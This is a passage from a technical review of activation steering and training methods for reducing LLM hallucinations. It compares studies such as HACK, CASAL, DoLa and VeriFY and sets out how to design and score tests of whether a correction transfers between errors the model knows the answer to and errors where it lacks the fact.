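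The method also helped much less on datasets the networks had not trained on, so much of what they learned was specific to one collection of questions. Accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version rose by 24.2 points when the networks had trained on TruthfulQA, but by only 6.2 when they had trained on Natural Questions and 7.6 when they had trained on TriviaQA. Networks trained on TruthfulQA raised accuracy by 5.2 points on Natural Questions and 3.7 on TriviaQA, compared with 17.2 and 14.5 for networks trained on those datasets.

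A method called USteer needs no labelled answers at all. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, use the model's own confidence to choose the direction. At a middle or upper layer, they find the token that the model would produce if it stopped there. With $z$ as the hidden state after the usual rescaling and $w$ as that token's output weights, their confidence score is

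$$g(z)=\frac{(w\cdot z)^2}{\lVert z\rVert^2}.$$

The score is high when the hidden state points in nearly the same direction as the weights or in exactly the opposite direction. For each token, the software computes the small change to the hidden state that would raise the score fastest and moves the state one step in that direction.

Liu and colleagues tested USteer on reasoning tasks, not on closed-book trivia. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 54.1% on commonsense questions and from 34.2% to 36.2% on school mathematics. The average gain across four datasets was 2.6 points, but it was 14.4 points for the 5% of answers in which the model was least confident. The researchers warn that the method may reinforce errors that the model already makes confidently. It would therefore be a poor choice for errors that a model makes confidently despite knowing the right answer.

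### One direction or several

Li and colleagues found signs that a single direction doesn't capture everything that separates true answers from false ones. After training a probe on a head, they trained a second probe restricted to a perpendicular direction, and it still did better than chance. A correction could therefore act in a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few directions.

Using a subspace to build the vector doesn't necessarily make the edit more flexible. As Huang points out, a method may use several directions to clean up a steering vector and then add the same cleaned vector to every state. Each state still moves along one line. If $B$ is a matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, a genuinely multidimensional edit has the form

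$$h'=h+B\,a(h),$$

where $a(h)$ says how far to move along each direction and depends on the current state. Such an edit could push the Greenland question one way and the Java Trench question another, and so correct both.

The evidence that more flexible corrections work better is mixed. In Liao and colleagues' comparison on TruthfulQA, a single difference of averages scored 69.0%. A method that combines several perpendicular probes into one vector scored 73.2%, and a more flexible method that applies projections to each state scored 72.3%. A method that rotates states instead of adding a vector to them reached 78.5%. These methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of directions. A cleaner test would keep the examples, the layers and the size of the edit the same, and change only whether the edit can vary with the state.

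### Training the correction into the weights

A fixed vector can be built into the model instead of being added at run time. Li and colleagues note that they can write theirs into the model's bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. The altered model then runs at its normal speed. But because the vector is constant, it shifts the hidden states in the same way whether or not the model can answer the question.

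*Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a small part of a model to reproduce the effect of steering its hidden states. The steering differs for each kind of question. The aim is for the model to keep answering questions it knows the answer to and to decline the rest.

CASAL begins by sampling ten answers to each question. A question counts as known if at least seven are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong, and the method drops the others. At one chosen layer, let $\bar a_k$ be the average hidden state for known questions and $\bar a_u$ the average for unknown ones. CASAL then sets a target for each question's own state $a$:

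$$t_k=a+\alpha(\bar a_k-\bar a_u),\qquad t_u=a+\alpha(\bar a_u-\bar a_k).$$

The targets push the two groups apart. Finally, the method trains a copy of one component of that layer to produce states as close as possible to the targets, and puts the trained copy into the model. No training example contains the words "I don't know". The method presumably works because the original model already declines to answer some unknown questions, and training makes the state that leads to declining more common.

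In these experiments, the hallucination rate is the share of unknown questions that the model tries to answer instead of declining. The table shows results for questions from a different part of each dataset than the training questions:

| Dataset | Hallucination rate, unknown | Refusals, known | Accuracy, known |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 74.4% | 18.2% | 91.1% |
| PopQA, after | 23.4% | 19.1% | 84.3% |
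| TriviaQA, before | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% |
| TriviaQA, after | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% |

The model declined many more unknown questions but also answered fewer known ones correctly. Accuracy and refusal rates add up to more than 100%, so accuracy must count only the questions the model answered. On that reading, the share of known questions it answered correctly fell from about 75% to 68% on PopQA and from 88% to 80% on TriviaQA. Another of the paper's tests showed almost no loss on TriviaQA, so the loss may depend on the training data.

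Yang and colleagues also trained the model on TriviaQA and tested it on EntityQA, a dataset of questions about people, places and works. They report that the hallucination rate fell from 50.7% to 11.7%, with accuracy on known questions steady at 95.8%. The size of this improvement is doubtful because the starting rate and accuracy match those for TriviaQA above to two decimal places, and elsewhere the paper gives EntityQA a starting accuracy of 88.6%. Someone may have copied the wrong figures into the table.

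With 640 training examples, CASAL matched or beat two standard fine-tuning methods that had 12,800. The model's scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and science hardly changed. Its hallucination rate on unknown questions was similar to that of a method that adds a steering vector at run time, but the run-time method made the model worse on questions it could previously answer.

As a remedy, though, CASAL suits errors caused by missing knowledge, because it makes the model decline "unknown" questions rather than correct its answers. A question can count as "unknown" even if the model answered it correctly up to three times out of ten, so the model sometimes withholds a fact it could have recalled.

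### How a bad correction shows itself

The most obvious failure is incoherent text. Simhi and colleagues' 2024 tests included questions with a passage, where the right answer was the one in the passage. A fixed edit to the residual stream raised the share of cases in which Llama-2-7B ranked that answer above its rival from 50% to 81%. Judged by ranking alone, the edit would have looked very successful, but the share of right answers in the generated text fell from 8.3% to 0.5%, and perplexity rose from 8.4 to 2,465. Asked when the film *Holes* came out, the edited model repeated the syllable "Hol".

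A correction can make a model give fluent but false answers, which are harder to notice than garbled ones. In an example from Zhan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was asked for the name of the villainous Gremlin and replied "I have no comment". After Inference-Time Intervention, it named a "Harry Futterman". The right answer is Stripe, so the correction had replaced a refusal with a false answer. With the heads that *REAL* selects, the model declined again and asked in effect which Gremlin the question meant. The researchers present this as a well-judged refusal, but the question has an answer, which the model still didn't give.

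A correction can also change the style of the answers more than their content. LITO, an earlier method, tries several correction strengths and picks one of the resulting answers. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, it raised the share of truthful answers from 69.5% to 84.6% but lowered the share of informative ones from 89.2% to 62.3%, so the joint score was lower than with no correction. Much of the apparent gain in truthfulness could have come from answers that contained less information.

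A correction may damage abilities that the target score doesn't measure. When Li and colleagues steered Vicuna, another instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, its joint score rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, but its cross-entropy on web text also rose from 2.63 to 3.36, roughly doubling its perplexity. Tests on unrelated tasks, and on questions the model answered correctly before the edit, can show whether this damage matters in practice.

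Finally, a gain may appear only at a steering strength chosen on the test data. Liu and colleagues compared groups of layers on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and reported each group's best accuracy across nine strengths. It was 69.0% for the lower layers and 69.4% for the middle and upper ones, compared with 68.6% without steering. The test had 229 questions, so these gains are only one or two more right answers, a difference that the best of nine tries could easily show by luck.

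Li and colleagues' procedure has a milder version of the problem. They computed their vectors without the test questions, but they chose the strength and the number of heads using 81 of the 817 benchmark questions on which they later reported results. Choosing the strength on separate questions avoids this. Repeating the search with a random vector of the same length would also show how much of the improvement comes from the search alone.

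## Designing and scoring a test of transfer

A test of transfer needs at least two corrections, one built from HK+ errors and one from HK- errors. The researcher applies each correction to new errors of both types, and also to questions the model already answers correctly, where it can do harm. The results form a grid with a row for each correction and a column for each group of questions.

### An invented example

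Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, makes 100 HK+ errors and 300 HK- errors, and never declines. All the numbers in this grid are invented:

| Vector added | 100 HK+ errors | 300 HK- errors | 600 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from HK+ errors | 20 corrected | 15 corrected | 30 turned wrong |
| Built from HK- errors | 40 declined | 150 declined | 60 declined |
| Random direction | 6 corrected | 4 corrected | 12 turned wrong |
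| Strength zero | No change | No change | No change |

The HK+ correction repairs 20% of the HK+ errors (20 answers) and 5% of the HK- errors (15 answers), but it breaks 5% of the right answers (30 answers), for a net gain of 5 right answers. A researcher who tested it only on HK+ errors would report a 20% success rate, although overall accuracy rose from 60.0% to 60.5%.

A net gain of five correct answers could easily be luck. McNemar's test compares the 35 answers that changed from wrong to right with the 30 that changed from right to wrong. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 60% of the time. At the same rates, a researcher would need roughly 10,000 questions to reach statistical significance.

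The net gain also depends on the mix of questions, so the rate in each column is more informative than the total. On a harder set with 300 right answers, 50 HK+ errors and 650 HK- errors, the same rates would give an expected gain of 10 + 32.5 − 15 = 27.5, mostly from transfer.

The HK- correction never produces a right answer, but it removes 190 false answers and 60 right ones. To show this, each cell of the grid should give separate counts of right, wrong and declined answers. Any questions the model already declines should have their own column, because a correction could make the model guess at them. HK+ errors that the model makes with high certainty should also have a column, since a method can do well on average and still fail on them. *HACK* introduced a separate measure for these errors, the CM-Score, for this reason.

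### Controls

All the groups should use the same prompt. HK+ errors arise under an altered prompt and the HK- label comes from a plain one, so if a researcher recorded each group's hidden states under its own prompt, the two vectors would differ partly because of the prompts. The two corrections should also be trained on the same number of examples, act on the same heads and use vectors of the same length.

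Any disturbance can turn some wrong answers into right ones, especially on HK+ questions, where the right answer may be a close second. Huang therefore recommends comparing a correction with random directions of the same size. In the invented grid, a random direction corrects six HK+ errors, so only 14 of the HK+ correction's 20 repairs can be credited to its direction. One random direction may be unusually good or bad, so a study should try many. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it is another check. If adding and subtracting repair about the same number of errors, the direction probably doesn't matter.

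In the zero-strength control, the researcher runs the whole procedure but adds nothing to the hidden states. With greedy decoding, the answers should stay the same, so any change points to a software fault or a numerical difference between runs. With sampling, some HK+ errors will disappear anyway, because the model often answers those questions correctly.

Besides keeping the test questions separate, the researcher should choose the strength of an HK+ correction without looking at any HK- errors, including those outside the test set. Otherwise the correction has been tuned to HK- errors, which are supposed to be new to it. Reporting results at every strength makes it easier to see how much they depend on this choice.

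Small decisions about scoring can matter as much as the strength of the fix. *DoLa* (2023) introduced a method that compares the predictions of a model's last layer with those of an earlier one. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, leaving out one rescaling step raised one of LLaMA-7B's scores from 52.2 to 63.8 but another only from 31.9 to 32.2. The researchers left the step out for that test alone because the scores were better. Researchers can avoid choosing a scoring procedure for its results by settling on one before they see the test results.

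Repeating the experiment with several seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices, shows whether a result depends on chance. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-14B to decline questions it would probably get wrong. The difference in score between two versions of the training reward was +0.051 with the first seed, +0.075 with the second and −0.019 with the third, so a single seed could have made either version look better.

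To estimate the uncertainty, they resampled the questions and seeds 10,000 times, using the same draws for both methods. They used 99% intervals instead of 95% because they had planned five comparisons. Testing two corrections on three groups gives six results, so it needs a similar adjustment for multiple comparisons.

### Coverage and two error rates

Once a model can decline, there are two ways to calculate its error rate. If $A$ means that the model answers and $E$ that its answer is wrong, Huang defines

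$$\text{coverage}=\Pr(A),\qquad R_{\text{sel}}=\Pr(E\mid A),\qquad R_{\text{joint}}=\Pr(E\cap A)=\text{coverage}\times R_{\text{sel}}.$$

$R_{\text{sel}}$ is the error rate among answered questions, and $R_{\text{joint}}$ is the error rate per question asked. In the invented example, they give different pictures:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Error among answered | Error per question asked |
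|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 600 | 400 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| HK+ correction | 605 | 395 | 0 | 100% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| HK- correction | 540 | 210 | 250 | 75% | 28% | 21% |
| Declining half at random | 300 | 200 | 500 | 50% | 40% | 20% |

Declining at random gives the lowest error rate per question asked, although it involves no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The error rate among answered questions stays at 40%, which shows this lack of ability. But that rate can also be misleading, because a model could bring it to zero by answering only a few very easy questions.

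Which correction is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. Terven and colleagues use a score that makes this explicit. With $c$ right answers and $x$ wrong ones out of $N$ questions,

$$U_\tau=\frac{(1-\tau)c-\tau x}{N}.$$

A declined question scores zero. Answering raises the expected score only when the answer's probability of being right exceeds the threshold $\tau$. At $\tau=0.5$, a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and the HK- correction scores 0.165 to the HK+ correction's 0.105. At $\tau=0.2$, a wrong answer loses a quarter as many points, and the HK+ correction scores higher, with 0.405 to 0.390.

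Comparing methods at equal coverage shows whether one is better at choosing which questions to answer or just declines more of them. Terven and colleagues trained a selector, a separate copy of the model that judges whether a proposed answer is right, and compared it with a filter based on the original model's judgement of its own answers. At a threshold of 0.65, each let through about 40% of the TriviaQA answers. Of the answers let through, 23.0% were wrong with the filter and 16.2% with the selector, so the selector was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

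The selector did less well on Natural Questions, which it had not been trained on. Averaged over two thresholds, its score was −0.012, compared with −0.031 for the filter. Declining every question would have scored zero, so neither method was worth using there.

### Hallucination F1

Another score compares the corrected model with the original one. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, propose it alongside VeriFY, a method that trains a model to check its answer with a second question before deciding whether to give it. With $c$ right answers, $x$ wrong ones and $d$ questions that the original model answered correctly but the corrected one declines, the score is

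$$P=\frac{c}{c+x},\qquad R=\frac{c}{c+d},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of given answers that are right. Recall, $R$, falls when the model starts to decline questions it used to get right. Hallucination F1 is high only if both are high. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the results in percentages were:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost by declining | Precision | Recall | F1 |
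|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 14.8 | – | 84.4 | – | – |
| Training to refuse questions it got wrong | 70.2 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 88.5 |
| Declining when sampled answers disagree | 58.4 | 2.1 | 21.5 | 96.6 | 73.1 | 83.2 |
| VeriFY, best version | 75.8 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 88.7 | 93.5 | 91.0 |

Having the model decline to answer when its sampled answers disagreed removed most of the false answers, but it gave the lowest F1 because it also removed more than a quarter of the right answers.

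One weakness of the score in a test of transfer is that it counts declining as justified whenever the original model's answer was wrong, even if the error was HK+ and the model had the fact. In the invented example, the HK- correction has a precision of 72%, a recall of 90% and an F1 of 80%. If the 40 HK+ questions it declines also counted as losses, recall would fall to 84% and F1 to 78%.

Recall also doesn't directly count right answers that become wrong. The invented HK+ correction makes 30 right answers wrong, but its recall is still 100% because it never makes the model decline to answer. These new errors lower precision, but the corrections on other questions hide the drop. Hallucination F1 can therefore summarise a row of the grid, but it can't replace the separate columns.

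Training a model to decline questions can also lose many more right answers on new data. Gemma-2-9B, trained to refuse, had a recall of 82.8% on TriviaQA, its training dataset, but only 42.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. A grid based on one dataset may therefore greatly understate how many right answers a correction would lose on another.

### A higher joint score with more false answers

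The main TruthfulQA result in *DoLa* shows how a combined score can hide a rise in false answers. The paper's method favours tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last one. *DoLa* reports that this raised the share of LLaMA-33B's answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. But the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, while the share of informative answers rose from 69.0% to 92.4%.

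Subtracting the joint score from the truthfulness score gives the share of answers that were true but uninformative, such as "I have no comment":

| Out of 100 questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 31.7 | 49.1 |
| True but uninformative | 30.8 | 7.3 |
| False | 37.5 | 43.6 |

The model gave far fewer evasive answers. For every 100 questions, it gave 17.4 more useful true answers and 6.1 more false ones. That is an improvement unless a false answer does nearly three times as much harm as a useful true one does good. Most people would accept that trade in a quiz, but they might not for medical questions.

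### How often current models guess

Current models also differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of 3,000 factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partly correct}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. In November 2026, it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 4%, for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

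A model can have a high hallucination rate even if only a small share of all its answers is false. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right, so its hallucination rate is also above 50%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

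A ranking of models therefore depends on how much weight each measure gets. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights accuracy on these questions at 10% and the hallucination rate at 5% in the company's overall index of model ability. Someone who mainly wants a model that avoids false statements might reverse those weights and prefer a different model.

### Expressing doubt instead of declining

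Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that most gains in factual accuracy have come from giving models more knowledge rather than making them better at recognising what they don't know. They suspect that improving this recognition is inherently difficult, because models may lack the information to tell all their errors from their correct answers.

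Calibration is different from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. AUROC measures discrimination, and published values for confidence measures on factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model had to discard 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. The loss was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

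The AA-Omniscience results partly support this argument. Claude Fable 5.2 leads because of how much it knows, even though it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't get right. But GPT-6 Astra guessed on only 51% of such questions, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported no loss of accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort also took first place on the benchmark in October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), so its low rate at medium effort probably doesn't come from declining nearly everything. Some recent models therefore seem to have become better at recognising what they don't know, although these scores don't show how many right answers they withheld.

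Yona and colleagues propose that models should express uncertainty instead of only answering or declining. A model unsure about Greenland's national animal could say that it thinks the answer is the polar bear but may be wrong. They would reserve "hallucination" for errors that a model states without such a qualification. The wording should match how consistently the model would give the same answer if asked again, because users can't tell which answers are less reliable if every answer has the same qualification.

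The proposal suits errors that a model makes with low certainty, such as hesitation and informed hedging. It does little for errors that a model makes with high certainty despite knowing the answer, because a model that accurately reported its certainty would still sound sure. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and leave them to be fixed by improving the model's knowledge. That remedy doesn't quite fit HK+ errors, because the model already has the fact.

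The definition of hallucination affects the results of a transfer test. If only errors stated without doubt count, a correction that added "I think" to every answer would reduce hallucinations to zero without changing a single fact. To prevent this, the researcher can record separately whether each answer is right and whether it expresses doubt. If the doubtful answers are wrong no more often than the others, the correction has changed only the wording.

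For corrections meant to remove errors altogether, Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the full trade-off between errors and right answers. A real improvement would keep more right answers at the same error rate.

### False transfer from faulty labels

A correction can seem to reduce every type of error when it has only changed how an automatic judge labels the answers. Suppose a model says that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, which also appears on its coat of arms. Both claims are true, but the reference answer is just "polar bear". A judge that requires the reference to support every claim would mark the reply as a hallucination. If steering shortened the reply to "polar bear", the judge would count the hallucination as fixed.

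Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, show that this mistake can be very common. They had people label 900 answers from three models as factually correct or not, then compared seven language models as judges. When told to judge whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4 marked 144 of Mistral-7B's 147 correct answers as hallucinations. When told to judge factual correctness instead, it marked only 40, but it also missed 17 real hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording, marking 28 correct answers as hallucinations with the first instructions and 24 with the second.

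When the researchers also removed the extra details from answers judged under the first instructions, the share of correct answers marked as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A correction that only shortened answers could therefore appear to greatly reduce both HK+ and HK- errors. To check for this, a researcher can remove extra details from both the unsteered and steered answers and see whether the improvement remains. Valjakka and colleagues also recommend telling the judge that a claim missing from the reference isn't necessarily false, and testing the judge on a small set of human labels.

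Exact matching can mark correct answers as errors. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses, with a language model proposing labels and a person checking them. Of the 62 responses that exact matching had marked as errors, 40 were correct. The sample was not designed to estimate the overall error rate. Correcting the reviewed labels only reduced the selector's advantage on TriviaQA from 0.0183 to 0.0180, probably because the same faulty labels affected both methods.

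Counting an output as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, as WACK does, can also create false repairs. A steered model that replied "polar bear or Arctic fox" would count as correct if either animal were the reference answer.

Checking every answer by hand is often impractical, but a researcher can start with those whose label changed. For the invented HK+ correction, that means 65 answers out of 1,000. It is also worth checking a sample of answers whose text changed but whose label didn't. If the program had marked a correct answer wrong and the correction then made it truly wrong, the label would stay the same and the grid would not show the damage.

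## What steering corrects when the knowledge is present and when it is missing

*HACK* has the fullest comparison of how steering affects the two types of error. Simhi and colleagues built one correction from HK+ errors and tested it on other HK+ errors, then did the same with HK- errors. They steered 48 attention heads at a strength of 5, used up to 1,000 examples of each label and averaged the results over three random splits. An error counted as corrected if the steered model's output contained the reference answer.

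### How many errors steering corrected

Each cell gives the percentage of HK+ errors corrected on TriviaQA, followed by the percentage of HK- errors:

| Model | Realistic | Truthful | Persona | Alice-Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.2 / 4.7 | 19.8 / 6.0 | 18.1 / 6.6 | 18.4 / 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.8 / 4.8 | 16.8 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 7.4 | 13.4 / 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.5 / 6.3 | 17.9 / 7.4 | 13.6 / 6.2 | 14.0 / 6.2 |

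Steering corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and about 5% to 7% of HK- errors. The correction rate was higher for HK+ errors in all twelve comparisons. It was 4.5 times the HK- rate for Gemma under the Realistic prompts, but only 1.8 times for Llama under the Alice-Bob prompt.

The model and the prompt had about equal effects on the share of HK+ errors that steering corrected. Averaged over the four prompt settings, this share was 19.4% for Gemma, 16.0% for Mistral and 15.5% for Llama. Averaged over the three models, it was about 18% under the Realistic and Truthful prompts and between 15% and 16% under the other two. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Gemma made only about 600 HK+ errors under the Realistic prompts, so each test set contained about 120, of which steering corrected about 26 (21%). Under the Truthful prompts, Gemma's rate had a standard deviation of 6.5 points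 across the three splits.

On Natural Questions, steering corrected 7% to 23% of HK+ errors and 2% to 7% of HK- errors. The two rates were closest for Gemma under the Alice-Bob prompt, at 7.3% and 4.9%. On both datasets, steering left more than three quarters of HK+ errors uncorrected even in the best case.

### The cost in right answers

The HK+ correction also turned 1% to 5% of right answers wrong on TriviaQA and 1% to 7% on Natural Questions. Simhi and colleagues call this effect minimal, but right answers greatly outnumber HK+ errors, so losing even a small share of them can outweigh the errors corrected.

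Gemma, for example, had the knowledge to answer 16,097 TriviaQA questions but got about 600 of them wrong under the Realistic prompts. At the reported rates, steering all 16,097 would correct about 127 errors and make about 170 right answers wrong. For Llama under the Truthful prompts, it would correct about 141 errors and make about 680 right answers wrong. The same calculation gives a net loss in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, all except Mistral on Natural Questions under the Truthful prompts. Some of these estimates are rough, since Gemma's loss rate of 1.1% corresponds to only about four lost answers in the three test sets combined.

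A detector that switched steering on only for likely errors could avoid much of the loss. Positive transfer to HK- questions could also make up for it. The calculation leaves out these questions, and the researchers did not test the HK+ correction on them. To break even on overall accuracy, the correction would also have to fix 0.6% of Gemma's HK- errors, but more than 7% of Llama's.

HK- errors are so common that steering can add many right answers even if it corrects only a small share of them. Gemma had 6,991 HK- questions on TriviaQA, and steering that corrected 4.7% of them would add about 327 right answers and lose about 85 others. The abstract of *Systematization, Analysis, and Mitigation of LLMs Hallucinations*, which describes the same framework, calls steering "effective only for HK+ hallucinations". That claim is too strong unless something other than steering caused the HK- gains.

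### A request for factual answers did about as well

Before the steering experiment, Simhi and colleagues (2024) had tried a much simpler remedy, an added instruction to answer factually. The table breaks down the percentage of errors it corrected:

| Model and dataset | HK+, Truthful | HK+, Persona | HK+, Alice-Bob | HK+, Snowballing | HK-, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 17.2 | 21.4 | 23.4 | 9.0 | 1.8–2.6 |
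| Gemma, NQ | 20.4 | 27.4 | 28.0 | 14.6 | 2.0–2.4 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 19.4 | 27.0 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 1.0–2.0 |
| Llama, NQ | 16.6 | 24.4 | 25.2 | 21.0 | 1.2–2.0 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 27.4 | 27.8 | 20.0 | 49.2 | 0.8–3.2 |
| Mistral, NQ | 34.2 | 35.2 | 23.0 | 51.0 | 1.4–3.0 |

The highest and lowest HK+ rates both come from the Snowballing prompts, where Mistral recovered from about half of the errors but Gemma recovered from only 9% to 15%.

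The two experiments share nine combinations of model and prompt on TriviaQA. In eight of them, the instruction corrected a larger share of HK+ errors than steering did. The exception was Gemma under the Truthful prompts, where steering corrected 19.8% and the instruction 17.2%. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers drew the test questions separately and did not report how many right answers the instruction turned into wrong ones. Still, steering requires access to the model's hidden states and adding a sentence to a prompt does not, so steering would need some other advantage to be worth the trouble.

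The Truthful prompts already told the model to be accurate, yet adding a second instruction to be accurate corrected 17% to 34% of the errors. This result and the limited overlap between the HK+ errors under different prompts suggest that the meaning of the instruction was not all that mattered, and that almost any change to the prompt might have helped. Many HK+ errors are thus easy to undo, so a correction rate of 13% to 21% is not in itself evidence that the steering vector represents truthfulness.

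Errors that a model makes with high certainty may be harder to correct. *HACK* does not report separate steering results for these errors, but it tests other methods on them. Two prompting methods did worst, methods based on certainty did somewhat better, and probes did best.

### What the experiment can say about transfer

Simhi and colleagues steered each type of error only with its own vector, so their experiment measures how well steering corrects each type, but not whether a correction for one type works on the other. The appendices add results for right answers, for Natural Questions and for other parts of the model, but none for steering one type of error with the other type's vector.

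Using separate vectors also makes the difference between the two types harder to interpret, because HK- errors may be harder to correct or the HK- vector may be worse. If that vector partly represents how obscure the subject is, it could make a question look less obscure to the model without supplying the answer. Applying both vectors to both types would separate the effect of the vector from the effect of the question.

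The appendices don't report results for random directions either, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether the HK+ correction does better than a random direction would. A random direction can change the outcome. In a story-steering experiment in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), it did so by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The direction chosen with a probe did better than the random one by 18 to 34 points.

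These results are also limited because the researchers built and tested each HK+ vector under the same prompt setting. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a vector meant to stop web agents from inventing page elements. Its effect differed between two prompt formats at every steering strength tested, and the paper concludes that the effect was entangled with the format. The HK+ vectors may have the same weakness, even though the probes in *HACK* worked well across prompts.

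### Does steering validate the labels?

Simhi and colleagues use the steering results to check their knowledge labels. They argue that steering can draw only on knowledge the model already has, so if the labels are accurate, it should correct many HK+ errors and few HK- errors. They found this pattern. The idea goes back to their earlier work on benchmarks, which proposed testing such corrections only on questions the model can answer, since correcting other errors requires outside knowledge.

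The premise implies only that steering needs stored knowledge to correct an error, so steering can still fail when the knowledge is present. It failed on about four fifths of the HK+ errors, where the model had given the right answer six times out of six. A test of knowledge based on steering would therefore wrongly classify most of these known facts as missing.

Steering can fail even when a model has the relevant knowledge. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B show 50 kinds of behaviour, and another model scored the results from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering struggles to "inject" knowledge. But the same model did well when prompted, so it must have had much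 of the relevant knowledge, which the steering vector failed to bring out.

The gap between HK+ and HK- could also arise if the model had encoded every HK- fact but could not easily recall it. On an HK+ question, the right answer is probably a close second, so almost any small change can restore it. On an HK- question, the right answer is likely to be much further behind, so steering would correct fewer of these errors.

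The results support a weaker claim, that the labels distinguish between questions whose right answers the model can easily be made to produce and questions whose right answers it can't. This fits Simhi and colleagues' description of knowledge as a spectrum, and the distinction is useful for deciding which errors to steer. Showing that the HK- facts are missing would require evidence that doesn't depend on getting the model to produce them, such as the encoding test by Calderon and colleagues.

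### Why some HK- errors became right answers

Simhi and colleagues attribute the few corrections of HK- errors in the prompting experiment to mislabelling, which probably explains some of the steering results too. Six attempts can miss facts that a model rarely recalls, or that it encodes but never produces, and steering could bring out either kind.

The change of prompt may explain another part. Researchers assign the HK- label under the plain prompt, but the steering results are listed by altered prompt. If the HK- questions were steered under those altered prompts, the model may have answered a few of them correctly before steering. This can't happen with HK+ errors, which are by definition wrong under the altered prompt. In the prompting experiment, a new prompt alone corrected 1% to 3% of HK- errors, which suggests roughly how large this effect could be.

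The search for good steering settings contains a hint of this. Simhi and colleagues compared different parts of Llama on a small validation set from Natural Questions:

| Part steered | Strength | HK+ corrected | HK- corrected | Right answers kept, HK+ vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Feed-forward blocks | 5 | 32.1% | 2.4% | 84.5% |
| Feed-forward blocks | 10 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 29.8% |
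| Attention blocks | 5 | 15.5% | 2.4% | 92.9% |
| Attention blocks | 10 | 17.9% | 2.4% | 82.1% |
| Attention heads | 5 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Attention heads | 10 | 28.6% | 3.6% | 89.6% |

The HK+ rate varied widely, but the HK- rate was 2.4% in five of the seven rows. The percentages are consistent with a validation set of 84 questions, in which 2.4% is two questions. If they were the same two each time, the model may have answered them correctly without steering. A run at zero steering strength would show whether it did.

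The table also shows that steering the feed-forward blocks corrected the most HK+ errors (32%), but it made about 15% of right answers wrong. The main experiment steered attention heads at a strength of 5 instead because that did the least damage.

The remaining possibility is that the steered model guessed correctly by luck. Llama's answer of "12 pipers" to the question about the Christmas song was wrong by one, so an edit that moved the model to a nearby number could have produced "eleven". Questions about colours, months or small numbers have few plausible answers, so any disturbance will sometimes produce the right one. A researcher could test for lucky guesses by asking the steered model the same question in several wordings. If the model has recovered the fact, its answer should usually stay correct across wordings, which often won't happen if it guessed.

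### Why two studies in 2026 found no correction

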